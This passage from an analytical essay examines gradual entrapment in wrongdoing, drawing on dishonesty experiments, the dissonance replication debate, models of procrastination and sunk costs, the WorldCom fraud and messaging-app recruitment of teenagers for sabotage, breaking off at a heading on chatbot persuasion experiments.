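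Other experiments do not show the same growth. In 2019, Johannes Abeler and colleagues analyzed 90 experiments in which people privately observed a random event, such as a die roll, and reported it for money. When people reported repeatedly, they showed no clear trend toward more or less honesty. In the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty declined slightly over time. The researchers note that their participants earned money from every successful round, while Sharot's were paid for one round chosen at random. They suspect that their participants got used to the rewards and so had less reason to lie.

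People may also save their cheating for the last opportunity, a pattern that *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) calls the cheat-at-the-end effect. This could make dishonesty rise late in an experiment even if nobody's feelings had changed.

If Sharot and her colleagues are right, whether a person's lies grow depends partly on who benefits from them. The freelancer is paid for her errands, so her lies could grow as the participants' lies did. A volunteer who lied only to help the client might keep telling lies of about the same size.

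### Finding excuses

People may also change what they believe about a wrong so that they can live with having done it. To study this, Andy Martens and colleagues ran an experiment in 2007 in which students dropped bugs into a machine that appeared to grind them up but left them unharmed. The researchers first told some students to kill one bug and others to kill several, then gave everyone a short period to kill as many as they liked. Among students who saw some similarity between themselves and bugs, those who had killed more at the start went on to kill more.

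This pattern suggests self-justification, because someone who feels nothing for a bug has no guilt to explain away. A person who does feel something can treat further killing as a sign that the first killing was acceptable. But an effect that appears only in some participants is less secure than one that appears in all. In *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within-Subjects in a Bug-Killing Paradigm*, Martens and Kosloff (2012) followed the same people over time and again reported escalation. However, the increase may partly reflect practice, since people get faster at a task as they repeat it, and this follow-up came from members of the original team. Findings about killing bugs also may not apply to harming a colleague.

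The psychologist Albert Bandura gave a fuller account of how people excuse harm. In his theory, people usually behave decently because they expect to reproach themselves if they don't. Moral disengagement is his term for the ways people switch off this self-reproach for a particular act while keeping their general standard. The freelancer can go on believing that stealing is wrong and still copy the file.

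She can excuse the copying in many ways. She might tell herself that the client is exposing a dishonest company, call the copying "sharing a document", or compare it with the far worse things her managers do. The client asked for the file, so she can treat the consequences as his responsibility, and other people may have given him information too. She can avoid finding out what happens to the file. If someone gets hurt, she can blame that person or come to see them as less deserving of concern. Each excuse makes the act seem less wrong, or less hers, and several would also excuse a larger request.

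Welsh and colleagues used Bandura's theory to explain their results. A small or ambiguous wrong needs only a modest excuse, and someone who has already accepted that excuse has to stretch it only slightly to cover the next wrong. This is plausible, but excuses can also come before a wrong. People also differ in how readily they disengage, so those still running errands after several months may be the ones who had excuses ready at the start.

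Researchers can test the role of excuses by making them harder to maintain. In an experiment by the economist Daniel Sgroi, making people more aware of their past dishonesty could reduce later lying, but in competitive tasks it made them more likely to lie. The reduction suggests that people had been able to lie partly because they were not thinking about what they had done. The increase fits self-justification better, though the reminder may also have made people think about how useful lying was.

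### The dispute over cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the usual explanation for why people would revise their beliefs after acting against them. The 39-laboratory experiment led by David Vaidis, described earlier, did not confirm the theory's prediction that people who write an essay against their own views change their minds more if they feel free to refuse.

*A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* did find that people who wrote an essay against their own views ended up less opposed to the position they had defended than people who wrote about a neutral topic. This was true whether or not the researchers had stressed that the writers were free to refuse. Perhaps people persuade themselves as they think of arguments. They may also infer from the essay that they do not mind the position very much, as self-perception theory would predict.

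Defenders of dissonance theory have another explanation. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones noted that people in the low-choice group still felt moderately free; their average rating was at the midpoint of the scale. If both groups felt free enough to experience dissonance, both should have changed their attitudes, and comparing them would reveal little. Pauer and colleagues suggested that modern consent forms make it hard to convince anyone that they have no choice. They reanalyzed the data and found that people who felt freer when writing against their views changed their attitudes more.

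Members of the replication team replied to these criticisms in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They accept that the point about choice justifies some skepticism about their result. But they found nine earlier studies whose low-choice groups felt even freer than their own did, and the researchers had interpreted all nine as support for the theory. They also note that the reanalysis was not planned in advance and shows only a correlation. For example, people with strong opinions may feel less free when arguing against them and also be less likely to change them.

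The Harmon-Joneses also objected to details of the procedure, including a short unrelated task before the essay that might have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people are almost always busy with something, so an effect that a brief task can remove should rarely appear in ordinary life. This is a strong reply for gradual entrapment, because the freelancer does a lot of other work between errands, and an effect that a few minutes of distraction could prevent would not explain much about her behavior.

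Earlier support for the prediction is also weaker than it looks from the number of studies. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 experiments that used the essay method. In half of them, the average group had 13.5 people or fewer, and none of the 104 was preregistered. An 80 percent chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (*d* = 0.43) requires 86 people in each of two groups, and none of the earlier experiments had that many. When studies this small report mostly positive results, many failed experiments have probably gone unreported.

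Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one method. But their result weakens the parts of the entrapment account that depend on it. These include Staw's explanation for why people keep funding their own bad investments and Milgram's argument that each shock gives the teacher another to defend. The result also weakens the idea that the freelancer will decide schedules are hardly secret because she feels uncomfortable about having passed one on. Without any such discomfort, she could still become used to lying, or conclude from her errands that she is someone who helps this client. Lock-in would keep her involved even if her beliefs did not change. Moral disengagement depends only partly on dissonance, because people can find an excuse before they have done anything that needs defending.

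In the multilab experiment, people's views shifted about as much whether or not the researchers had emphasized choice. Under the classic theory, helpers change their beliefs most when they feel they chose to help, so a recruiter who gives orders or pays generously should change them less. If the experimental result holds outside the laboratory, an employee whose boss tells her to write a defense of a harmful project could come to believe what she writes as readily as one who volunteers.

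## Why stopping costs more at each step

The freelancer may carry on with errands that she still thinks are wrong, because each one makes leaving more expensive.

If she had stopped after collecting press releases, she would have had nothing to explain. Once she had passed on the schedule, stopping would have meant admitting, at least to herself, that she had told a stranger when a colleague would be at his desk. After she took the file, she would also have had to admit to a theft, and after the interview with the investigator, to a lie. To stop on principle now, she has to admit to everything she has done, whereas running the next errand adds only one more thing and lets her put off that admission for a few more weeks. Milgram thought the "teachers" in his obedience experiments faced much the same comparison whenever they considered breaking off.

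### Shame and lock-in

Stopping would also make her feel ashamed and think worse of herself. If she refuses an errand because it is wrong, she can hardly go on thinking that the last one was fine. *Rationalizing the Past* (Eyster, 2002) presents an economic model of this kind of discomfort. In the model, people dislike knowing that they would have been better off if they had chosen differently, so they choose present actions that make their past ones look right. For example, someone who has bought too much land for a factory might build too large a factory to justify the purchase, and someone who has bought too little might build one that is too small. By the same logic, a person who refused the client's first request would have a reason to keep refusing, since agreeing later would make the first refusal look pointless. Eyster assumes that people have this taste for consistency, so his model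 depends on the evidence for self-justification, which the failed dissonance replication has weakened.

Lock-in is separate from how a person sees herself. If she stopped, she could face dismissal, prosecution or the loss of a client's fees, whether or not she felt ashamed. She might also feel shame about something nobody could ever find out.

Lock-in and shame also depend on different things. A promise of immunity would remove the threat of prosecution but not her shame, which a sympathetic friend might ease. Other people control lock-in, and the client may benefit from increasing it. He has less control over her shame, though he could make it worse by reminding her of what she has done.

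Pay can keep people in a project because they would lose it by quitting, or because they feel they owe work in return. Milgram's participants could keep their pay if they quit, yet *Money-Talk and Situational Power in the Milgram Obedience Experiments* reports that two thirds of the people who disobeyed in his most famous conditions offered to give it back. Perhaps they felt that keeping the money obliged them to finish the session. The offers don't prove that this sense of obligation had kept anyone giving shocks, because returning the money may also have been a polite way to leave.

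### Putting off the refusal

In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the economist George Akerlof treated excessive obedience as similar to putting off chores. His example of procrastination was a parcel he needed to send. Every day for months, he resolved to send it the next day. Disobeying now likewise seems harder than disobeying later, so a person keeps meaning to refuse and keeps obeying, even if their beliefs don't change and the penalty for refusing doesn't rise.

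Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, set out the arithmetic of the parcel. Sending it takes effort worth *c*, and each day of delay costs *x*. A cost that he must bear today feels *b* times as large as the same cost later, where *b* is somewhat more than 1. Sending the parcel today therefore feels like a cost of *bc*, and sending it tomorrow feels like *c* + *x*. He waits whenever

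(*b* − 1)*c* > *x*.

Suppose the effort is worth $50, a day's delay costs $1 and *b* is 1.1. Sending the parcel today feels like $55 and sending it tomorrow feels like $51, so he waits. The next day he makes the same comparison and waits again. After 100 days he has lost $100, at $1 a day, by avoiding a $50 chore that he still has to do.

The same inequality can describe the freelancer. Let *c* be how bad it would be for her to refuse the client, and *x* how much the next errand troubles her beyond what it pays, both measured in dollars. If *c* is $1,000 and *b* is again 1.1, she will do any errand that troubles her by less than $100, intending each time to refuse the next one. Sending a parcel takes the same effort every day, but refusing the client gets worse for her over time. Once *c* reaches $3,000, she will put up with errands that trouble her by almost $300, so the requests can get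 worse without making her any quicker to refuse. If she foresaw that waiting would raise *c*, she would count the increase against waiting and might refuse sooner.

Akerlof applied his models to cults, gangs and drug use as well as to people who save too little. The models suit people who object to what they are doing while they do it, as many of Milgram's teachers did. But someone who keeps delaying is not necessarily making a mistake. The freelancer might have a good reason to wait if her rent is due this week and she will have other work next month. One way to tell whether she is making a mistake would be to offer her a binding arrangement now to quit next month. She should want it if she keeps putting off a refusal she really intends, but not if she is content with the work.

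### Ten steps, worked through

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a growing cost of stopping can trap someone. A helper faces ten successive steps, each of which pays 2. The moral cost of a step is how much it troubles him, measured in the same units as his pay. It is 1 for step 1, 2 for step 2, and so on. If he stops before step *n*, he incurs a penalty equal to a fraction *q* of the total moral cost of the steps he has already taken, which comes to *q*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2. This penalty can stand for shame, lock-in or both.

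A short-sighted helper compares only the two costs in front of him. He takes step *n* as long as its moral cost, less the pay, is below the cost of stopping:

*n* − 2 < *q*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Next step | Its moral cost less pay | Cost of stopping if *q* = 0.5 | Cost of stopping if *q* = 0.2 | He goes on if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | (always goes on) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
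| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 8 | 22.5 | 9 | 0.18 |

With *q* at 0.5, he completes all ten steps, taking on moral costs of 55 for pay of 20. He would have refused that bargain if it had been offered as a whole. He would also have refused step 10 if it had been the first thing asked of him, because it costs 10 and pays 2. With *q* at 0.2, he stops before step 3, because going on would cost him a net 1 and stopping costs 0.6.

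The last column peaks at one third, at steps 3 and 4, then falls because the cost of the next step rises linearly while the cost of stopping rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. A helper whose *q* is above one third therefore never stops, however long the ladder is. Steps 3 and 4 are the hardest for a recruiter to get people past. By step 10, only a helper with a *q* below about 0.18 would still stop. An amnesty, which lowers the cost of stopping, has to be more generous the later it comes. For a helper with a *q* of 0.5, cutting that cost by a third is enough at step 4, but at step 10 it takes a cut of almost two thirds.

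Leading one helper through all ten steps saves the recruiter money only if he needs the earlier steps. He pays this helper 20 for ten steps that would cost him more than 55 if he hired a different person for each. If he wants only the tenth, he can hire a stranger to do it for slightly more than 10.

If *q* is below 1, a helper who looks ahead takes the first step and then stops. The first step gains him 1 and stopping afterward costs him *q*, so if *q* is 0.5, his net gain is 0.5. The reward for step 2 is no greater than its moral cost, and taking that step would raise his cost of stopping to 1.5. Each later step would leave him even worse off.

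*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of stopping cost, a fixed multiple of everything already spent, to compare people who know about their bias with people who don't. In one example, a slot machine pays $10 one time in three. The casino charges $3 for the first round and $4 for the second, so the first round gains a player 33 cents on average. Suppose he loses it, and quitting would hurt him by a third of what he has spent, or $1. Playing again would lose him only 67 cents on average, so he plays again. A player who knows he would do this stays away from the machine, because he would lose 11 cents on average over the whole game. Unlike this player, the helper who looks ahead can safely take one step, because he expects to stop there.

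Players who are unaware of the bias can lose far more. Kleinberg and colleagues describe these players as always believing that they will take one more step and then give up. Suppose someone has spent $10 on a project that no longer has any chance of a reward, and quitting feels as bad to him as losing half of everything he has spent so far. He will pay $5 to put off quitting, then $7.50, then $11.25. After ten such payments he has spent about $577 in total. Kleinberg and colleagues see a danger in marketing that makes the first step cheap, such as an investing app that gives new customers a free stock.

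Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, combined this stopping cost with the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. People in their model who foresee their procrastination, but not the pull of what they have already spent, can still run up enormous losses. Those who foresee both never start something they will not finish. They can even use the pull to their advantage, for example by buying the more expensive of two gym memberships because they expect the thought of wasting it to get them to class.

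### What the results depend on

The arithmetic illustration does not show how large *q* is for real people, and its result depends heavily on several assumptions.

A recruiter can keep a helper only if each step is small compared with everything before it. If the moral costs doubled from 1 to 2 to 4, the helper with a *q* of 0.5 would stop before step 3, because going on would cost him 2 after pay and stopping would cost 1.5. Once the pay is too small to matter, a helper will go on only if the next step multiplies the total moral cost by at most 1 + *q*, which for this helper means an increase of at most half.

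The penalty for stopping also has to keep growing. Shame might grow, but some kinds of lock-in do not, since the freelancer can lose her job only once. If the penalty were a flat 5 at any point after the first step, the helper would take six steps and then quit. A large fixed penalty can keep people in a harmful project for a long time, but it cannot keep them there if the requests keep getting worse. Criminal liability is in between, because further offenses can add to a sentence but the first one may already end a person's career.

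The argument also assumes that going on spares the helper the cost of stopping, but someone may find out anyway. Suppose that each step carries some risk of discovery, and that a helper who is found out bears *q* times the moral costs of all his steps, including the latest. If *q* is 0.5, a 20 percent risk is enough to make him stop before step 4, but stopping him before step 10 requires a risk of about 53 percent. Policing that deters a helper early on may therefore fail to deter one who has taken many more steps.

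Gradual entrapment works only if the helper is short-sighted or doesn't know that more requests will follow. If he believes each request is the last, he reasonably weighs that request alone against stopping, so he behaves just like a short-sighted helper even if he plans carefully. A recruiter can therefore lead a prudent person up the ladder by hiding how long it is, as the freelancer's client did.

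A stronger conscience does not necessarily keep people in a harmful project longer. People who feel more ashamed may find it harder to own up, but they probably also mind the next step more. If every act troubled the helper 50% more, he would stop before step 2 even with a *q* of 0.5, since going on would leave him worse off by 1 after pay, and stopping by only 0.75. This fits Burger and his colleagues' finding that people who spoke of feeling responsible for the learner tended to stop early.

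### When every step is worth taking

In the illustration, the later steps are not worth taking in themselves, and the helper takes them only to avoid the losses that stopping would bring. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which a person can stop without loss and every step looks worth taking, but the result is still a disaster.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may try out different settings, and then he must either stay where he is or move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never move back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each move seems to bring him $10,000 without adding to his pain. At the top setting he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return it all to be back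 at 0.

The self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 with the money to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another". Quinn's examples include eating and smoking. One more bite doesn't visibly change anyone's weight, but thousands of extra bites do.

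A natural response is that some steps aren't worth taking. If the man would pay more than $10 million to escape the pain, and the harms of the steps add up, then the average step does him more than $10,000 of harm. So at least one step isn't worth taking, even though he can't feel it. He might be able to detect such a step by comparing the settings before and after it with 0 instead of with each other. But this response assumes that pain divides into 1,000 amounts that can be added together, which someone who finds the puzzle convincing will probably reject.

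Quinn thought that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But when he reaches, say, setting 200, he will still prefer 201 and be free to choose it. On the usual theory of rational choice, he would be wrong to pass up something he prefers, so Quinn's solution requires giving up part of that theory. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers one approach, which is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The man at setting 200 has learned nothing he did not expect when he made his plan, which seems a good reason to keep to it.

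The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman trace the problem to vagueness in a paper whose presentation The Varsity covered in *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009). The man wants both money and a life without serious pain. No particular setting marks the end of such a life, just as no particular hair marks the start of baldness, so he has to stop somewhere, but there is no single correct place. This seems to describe his situation well, but it gives him little help in deciding when to stop, and a person who may stop at any of a hundred settings can easily pass all of them.

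The freelancer's errands vary too much to fit Quinn's puzzle. It better describes a clerk who spends nine minutes on each appeal against a refused welfare benefit, and whose manager asks her every week to take ten seconds less. She probably couldn't find an appeal whose outcome had been changed by any single cut. But after a year she would be spending 20 seconds on each, and many people would have lost money they were owed. An amnesty would not help her, because she could have refused any of the cuts without having much to confess. A minimum time per appeal, chosen before the cuts began, would give her a reason to refuse the first cut that went below it.

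## How employers and recruiters have used rising requests

The helper in the ten-step example keeps going if he believes each request is the last. In October 2000, managers at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, asked an accountant named Betty Vinson to help with an improper entry in the company's books and told her it would never happen again. She took part in similar entries every quarter until the spring of 2002.

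### The WorldCom accountants

WorldCom's biggest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to carry its customers' calls and data. In 2000 these costs were growing faster than revenue, and the company was about to miss the profit that Wall Street expected. According to a 2003 account in the magazine CFO, Vinson's manager, Buford Yates, told her and her colleague Troy Normand that executives wanted to use $828 million from reserves, the money set aside for future bills, to make that quarter's expenses look smaller. All three thought this was improper. They made the entry after Yates said that he was unhappy about it too, but that the company's controller, David Myers, had promised it would not happen again.

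Unlike the freelancer, Vinson knew from the start that the entry was wrong. Later that month she and Normand said they planned to resign. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, invited them to his office and compared the company to an aircraft carrier with planes in the air. He said they could leave only once the planes had landed. He also told them that they had done nothing illegal, that he would take full responsibility and that the entry would not recur.

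Vinson's husband urged her to quit. She stayed because she earned more than he did, the family depended on her insurance, and she was anxious about looking for a job in middle age. She also reasoned that if one of the country's most admired finance chiefs approved of the entry, she was in no position to question it.

By April 2001 the reserves had run out, and Sullivan ordered the accountants to record line costs as assets, as if the company had bought equipment. This would spread the expense over many years. Vinson thought it was even harder to defend. A person close to her told CFO magazine that she felt trapped, because threatening to resign again would not help and she had no other job to go to. She decided to look for one and went along in the meantime.

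The amounts below come from a complaint against Vinson and Normand by the U.S. securities regulator, the SEC (2002), and from *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003). The report covers an investigation for WorldCom's board and also describes how staff reacted.

| Quarter | Cut in reported line costs | Main method | Reaction inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2000 | $828 million | Releasing reserves | Vinson and Normand objected, complied, then planned to resign |
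| Q4 2000 | $407 million | Releasing reserves | Senior tax staff learned of it later and were concerned |
| Q1 2001 | $771 million | Recording costs as assets | Vinson, Normand and Yates objected, then complied |
| Q2 2001 | $610 million | Recording costs as assets | Staff in two other departments voiced concerns to each other |
| Q3 2001 | $743 million | Recording costs as assets | Staff expected the entry and asked if there would be more |
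| Q4 2001 | $941 million | Recording costs as assets | One department would not make the entry, and a manager in another refused to help |
| Q1 2002 | $818 million | Recording costs as assets | Normand and a department head refused to arrange the entry, and Vinson made it |

According to Santa Clara University's ethics page, cited earlier, $3.8 billion in wrongly booked expenses built up over 13 quarters, but by the investigators' count it took only the last five.

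WorldCom is a poor example of rising requests if the measure is the size of each entry, because the amounts did not rise steadily and the first was the second largest. The case looks more like one very large request that managers kept repeating, although the second method was more blatant than the first and each entry gave the accountants more to confess. There may have been one smaller step beforehand, though the jump from its $50 million to $828 million was hardly gradual. Beresford and colleagues found that in the second quarter of 2000, Vinson made an entry releasing $50 million in reserves after the acting finance chief of a subsidiary refused to do so. They could interview her only about accounting procedures, so they do not report whether she thought that entry was wrong.

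### Why one exception led to another

Earlier false accounting entries created part of the pressure for new ones. In early 2001, when the real ratio of line costs to revenue was about 50 percent, Myers told managers to bring it back to the 41 percent that WorldCom had reported a year before. The company had reached that figure only by releasing reserves, and those reserves were now gone.

Darley (2005), in *The Cognitive and Social Psychology of Contagious Organizational Corruption*, describes the same trap at Kurzweil Applied Intelligence. Its chief executive let salespeople count orders that arrived a few days after the quarter ended. Each order counted early left the next quarter further short, so they had to count more orders early. Eventually they were counting orders from far into the next quarter and forging customers' signatures. This kind of escalation can happen without anyone becoming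 more tolerant of fraud, because the first exception creates a shortfall and somebody has to either fill it or admit how it arose.

Vinson kept hoping that each transfer would be the last. In late April 2002, Normand and Yates calculated on the back of the company's financial plan that the transfers would have to continue at least until the end of the year. They told Vinson, and all three agreed to make no more improper entries and informed Myers. This fits the ten-step example, in which a helper who can see the remaining steps has a reason to stop. But the calculation may not have been the only reason they stopped, since all three were already distressed and Yates had already consulted a lawyer. They did not go to the authorities until two months later, after internal auditors had asked Vinson to justify the transfers and she could not.

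Much of this account comes from unnamed people close to the accountants, who spoke while Vinson was awaiting sentencing and had an interest in appearing reluctant. It also conflicts with other evidence in places. CFO reports that Vinson made and backdated the entries for the first quarter of 2001, but Beresford and colleagues found that a manager made them on Normand's instructions. Vinson's trial testimony supports the main points. According to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Accountants Take Stand in Ebbers Trial*, she said that she drafted a resignation letter in 2000 and that Sullivan asked the accountants to help him get through the quarter.

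Vinson received five months in prison and five months of house arrest, while Normand got probation. CBS News' *WorldCom Accountant Gets Jail Time* reports that the prosecutor thought Vinson more culpable because she had used her own judgment about how to alter the figures. The judge said the conspiracy might have ended early if Vinson had refused. It might have, but one person's refusal could protect that person without stopping the fraud. When the finance head of another division repeatedly refused to make a $150 million entry, Vinson's department made it anyway.

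### How the entries became routine

In 2003, the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed an explanation for how corruption becomes normal in an organization. *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?* (Aizawa, 2019) lists the explanation's three parts: institutionalization, in which a practice that leaders started becomes routine; rationalization, in which people find excuses for it; and socialization, in which newcomers learn to treat it as normal. Anand says in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* that corrupt behavior usually "creeps up on people" who did not set out to be corrupt.

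WorldCom showed signs of all three. By the third quarter of 2001, staff were waiting for the entry before they finished their reports. They called the transfers "non-cash adjustments", and Myers passed on one of the amounts on a Post-it note. Some employees told the investigators they had assumed Sullivan had found a loophole. Accountants in Vinson's department often entered round sums of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars without supporting documents. Many of them, including some with professional qualifications, saw their job as simply entering numbers.

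But the theory is supposed to explain how upright people can take part in corruption without feeling conflicted, and many people at WorldCom did feel conflicted. Vinson, for example, lost weight and woke at night. Refusals also became more common over time, as the table shows, when they should have become rarer if each entry made the next more acceptable. One manager concluded in the second quarter of 2001 that the accounting was wrong, kept helping through the third, and refused in the fourth. His boss took over the task, and did it again the following quarter because he feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status. Lock-in seems to explain the boss's conduct better than a change in his standards.

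The people who knew least were often the most at ease. The manager who made the $771 million entry had no concerns about it at the time, and the one who made the $150 million entry could not remember it. The routine may have worked on them mainly by giving them no reason to ask questions. Darley argues that people often take the first corrupt step quickly, without considering whether it is ethical, and that their colleagues then accept it as legitimate. His account fits the late orders at Kurzweil better than it fits Vinson's first large entry, which she and her colleagues immediately recognized as wrong.

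### Recruiting strangers by message

Vinson's bosses controlled her salary before they asked her for anything improper. A handler who recruits strangers through a messaging app has no such power at first, but he can offer money and lie about who he is. This makes him the closest human counterpart to software that recruits people. Handlers have worked this way on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine, and elsewhere in Europe.

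Russian recruiters give people increasingly serious tasks, according to Andrii Niebytov, the deputy head of Ukraine's National Police. In Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Ukrainian outlet Babel, he dates systematic Russian recruitment to early 2024. The first job may be to photograph a place or deliver a parcel. Later ones can include arson, bombing and killing. Police say that handlers use threats or blackmail to keep control of recruits who are already involved.

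Texty's *Game over* describes a vocational student in Dnipro whose handler first asked him for a photograph of a pickup truck. After the student sent it, the handler offered him $2,000 to burn the truck, which he did. The student might not have known what the photograph was for, but he can't have misunderstood the second request, and the money seems to have been enough to persuade him.

Handlers tend to make threats after the crime. According to Texty, handlers who had told teenagers that nothing could happen to them begin to quote the criminal code and threaten to tell the teenagers' parents. They also urge recruits to keep quiet, which cuts the recruits off from anyone who might help them stop. Handlers on both sides ask for a video of the job, which proves that the recruit has earned the money but is also evidence against him.

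Other recruits knew much less. In Boryspil, near Kyiv, two boys aged 16 and 14 burned a cabinet of railway equipment for about $200. Their handler wrote in Ukrainian and told them that his company would install a new one under contract. They knew they were destroying property, but apparently thought they were part of a business scheme. After paying them, he told them to burn another. Two friends in Kharkiv, aged 15 and 16, saw nothing criminal in what they were doing. The Irish Times reported in 2025 that they had photographed air defense positions in what they believed was a game with a cash prize. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russia used their information for air strikes on the city.

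Recruits can also be in danger without knowing it. In March 2025, two boys aged 15 and 17 carried a bag containing a bomb to a railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk. The bomb exploded early, killing one of them and injuring the other. Ukrainian officials allege that the handlers set it off remotely.

Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026) describes anonymous clients who hire teenagers in Russia to set fires, mostly along railways. The clients often say the job is insurance fraud and do not mention that Russian courts treat it as sabotage or terrorism. The teenagers generally know that they are committing a crime, but not how serious it is or whom they are working for. Some videos of the fires have appeared on the social media accounts of Ukraine's military intelligence agency. In one case, Russian investigators say that two men, aged 36 and 20, forced three minors to start fires by threatening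 them with legal trouble, and kept the client's money.

Elsewhere in Europe, OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes young men recruited in Latvia in 2022 who spied on a NATO air base, sprayed graffiti on an Estonian military building and allegedly committed arson in Ukraine. That the same group did all three does not establish that each task prepared its members for the next, although such tasks could form a series of rising requests. A study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, calls such recruits "agents for a day", according to a Sky News report carried by Fosse 107 in January 2026. The phrase suggests a single job rather than a long entrapment.

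The available figures count different things, so they cannot be added together.

| Whose figures | Period | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, in The Irish Times | Spring 2024 to June 2025 | More than 700 arrests for spying, arson and bomb plots directed by Russia; about 175 were minors |
| SBU, in Texty | 2025 | 800 crimes by Russian services; a quarter of recruits were minors |
| Ukraine's National Police, in Euromaidan Press | 2024 | 9 terrorist attacks using Ukrainian recruits |
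| Ukraine's National Police, in Euromaidan Press | 2025 | 61 attacks, including 27 that police stopped in preparation |
| Ukraine's National Police and SBU, in Euromaidan Press | Part of 2026 | 31 attacks, with another 14 prevented |
| Mediazona, on Russia | February 2022 to July 2026 | At least 240 minors detained in sabotage and terrorism cases |

Security services on both sides have reasons to blame the enemy. The human rights group Memorial says that Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, has also used provocations, so some of the "clients" may have been Russian officers.

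### How many recruits climbed a ladder?

Many recruits seem to have skipped the harmless first steps. Mediazona found that clients usually ask newcomers to set something on fire straight away, and that most recruits get caught at that stage. Some went further, including a group led by a 16-year-old from Krasnoyarsk that burned railway equipment and a locomotive in December 2022. Two of its members then traveled to the Far East to attack fighter jets. According to a witness, the client had promised about $260 for burning equipment cabinets, $2,000 for the locomotive and $800,000 for a jet. The promised pay rose so steeply that the earlier fires may have had little to do with the pair's willingness to attack the jets.

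Undercover reporters have also received serious requests at the outset. Journalists for OCCRP invented a 26-year-old Estonian who answered a recruiter's advertisement in July 2024. In one short conversation, the recruiter offered him money to burn military vehicles and commit murder. The recruiter suggested starting with a practice exercise, but only after making the purpose plain. The recruiter's account had "Bot" in its name, but a person seems to have written most of the messages. *Why are young Russians becoming 'saboteurs'?* (Strelnikov, 2024) describes a similar test in which a reporter for the German broadcaster DW posed as a schoolboy from St. Petersburg. The chat began with a price list for arson, from $3,000 for a transformer to $10,000 for a plane.

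These two conversations don't show how common direct requests are, but officials from four European security agencies told the journalists that the Estonian exchange closely resembled real cases. An Estonian security expert called this approach "trash fishing" because so few people respond and it costs so little. A recruiter who can contact thousands of people has less need to persuade anyone gradually, because he can look for the few who are already willing.

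The FSB has inadvertently provided some evidence that such people exist. In March 2026, its branch in the Sverdlovsk region admitted to what it called a "social experiment", in which it offered people money for any job, including sabotage. It found ten who agreed within three hours and handed them to the police. This resembles making a large request without smaller ones first, but the FSB did not say how many people it had asked, so the rate of agreement can't be compared with the rate for gradually rising requests.

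Most known recruits acted for money. Russian authorities said that 205 of the 240 minors in Mediazona's count acted to earn money, and an SBU spokesperson told The Irish Times that most of those arrested in Ukraine had acted knowingly, although some were duped. Money is a simpler explanation than gradual entrapment for many cases, but it does not rule entrapment out, because a small payment for a photograph might make a larger one for arson more tempting.

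Accounts of rising requests can also confuse the escalation of a whole campaign with the escalation of what one recruit is asked to do. The same SBU spokesperson said that Russia's campaign began in spring 2024 with burning cars and railway equipment, moved on to military recruitment offices, and by early 2025 was using Ukrainians as suicide bombers. Different people may have carried out each stage, so someone who delivered a bomb may never have burned a car.

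Blackmail is better evidence of entrapment, since it gives recruits a reason to continue that they did not have at the start. But handlers can also use threats from the start, before a person has done anything for them. Euromaidan Press describes callers who pose as SBU officers, accuse people of crimes such as financing Russia, and offer to drop the charges in return for criminal work.

None of these sources gives the share of recruits who moved from harmless tasks to serious ones, and arrest records would be a poor guide to it. Suppose a handler asks 1,000 people to take a photograph and another 1,000 to commit arson, and that 20 people in each group would commit arson for money whatever they were asked first. In the first group, 100 people take the photograph, including those 20, who later start fires. The police then arrest all 40 arsonists and find that half of them began with a photograph.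 Starting with a small request would seem to explain half the cases, although it persuaded nobody to commit arson. The 80 people who took a photograph and then refused to go further would probably never come to the attention of the police.

Arrests can also hide escalation. Someone whom the police catch after one fire cannot go on to a bombing, and recruits who avoid capture may have gone on to more serious acts than anyone in the files. Viktor Yahun, a former deputy head of the SBU, tells Texty that handlers can use a child only once or twice. If he is right, most recruits receive very few requests, because the police catch them or handlers discard them rather than because they refuse.

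Handlers' own messages would be better evidence. Investigators who recovered them could count everyone a handler approached, record what he first asked each person to do, and see where people stopped. Some people contact the authorities after turning a recruiter down. Ukraine's juvenile police had heard from about 50 minors by the end of May 2025, and the National Police now puts the number of children who have reported approaches at 260. Neither total separates children who rejected the first message from those who had already done one or two jobs.

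## Experiments in which an AI asks people to act

Police files leave out most of the people who turned a recruiter down. When a chatbot makes the requests in an experiment, researchers can count the people who refuse and randomly assign who gets which request. Several teams have done this with thousands of participants, and one team tried a strategy based on foot-in-the-door research.

### A ladder of pledges

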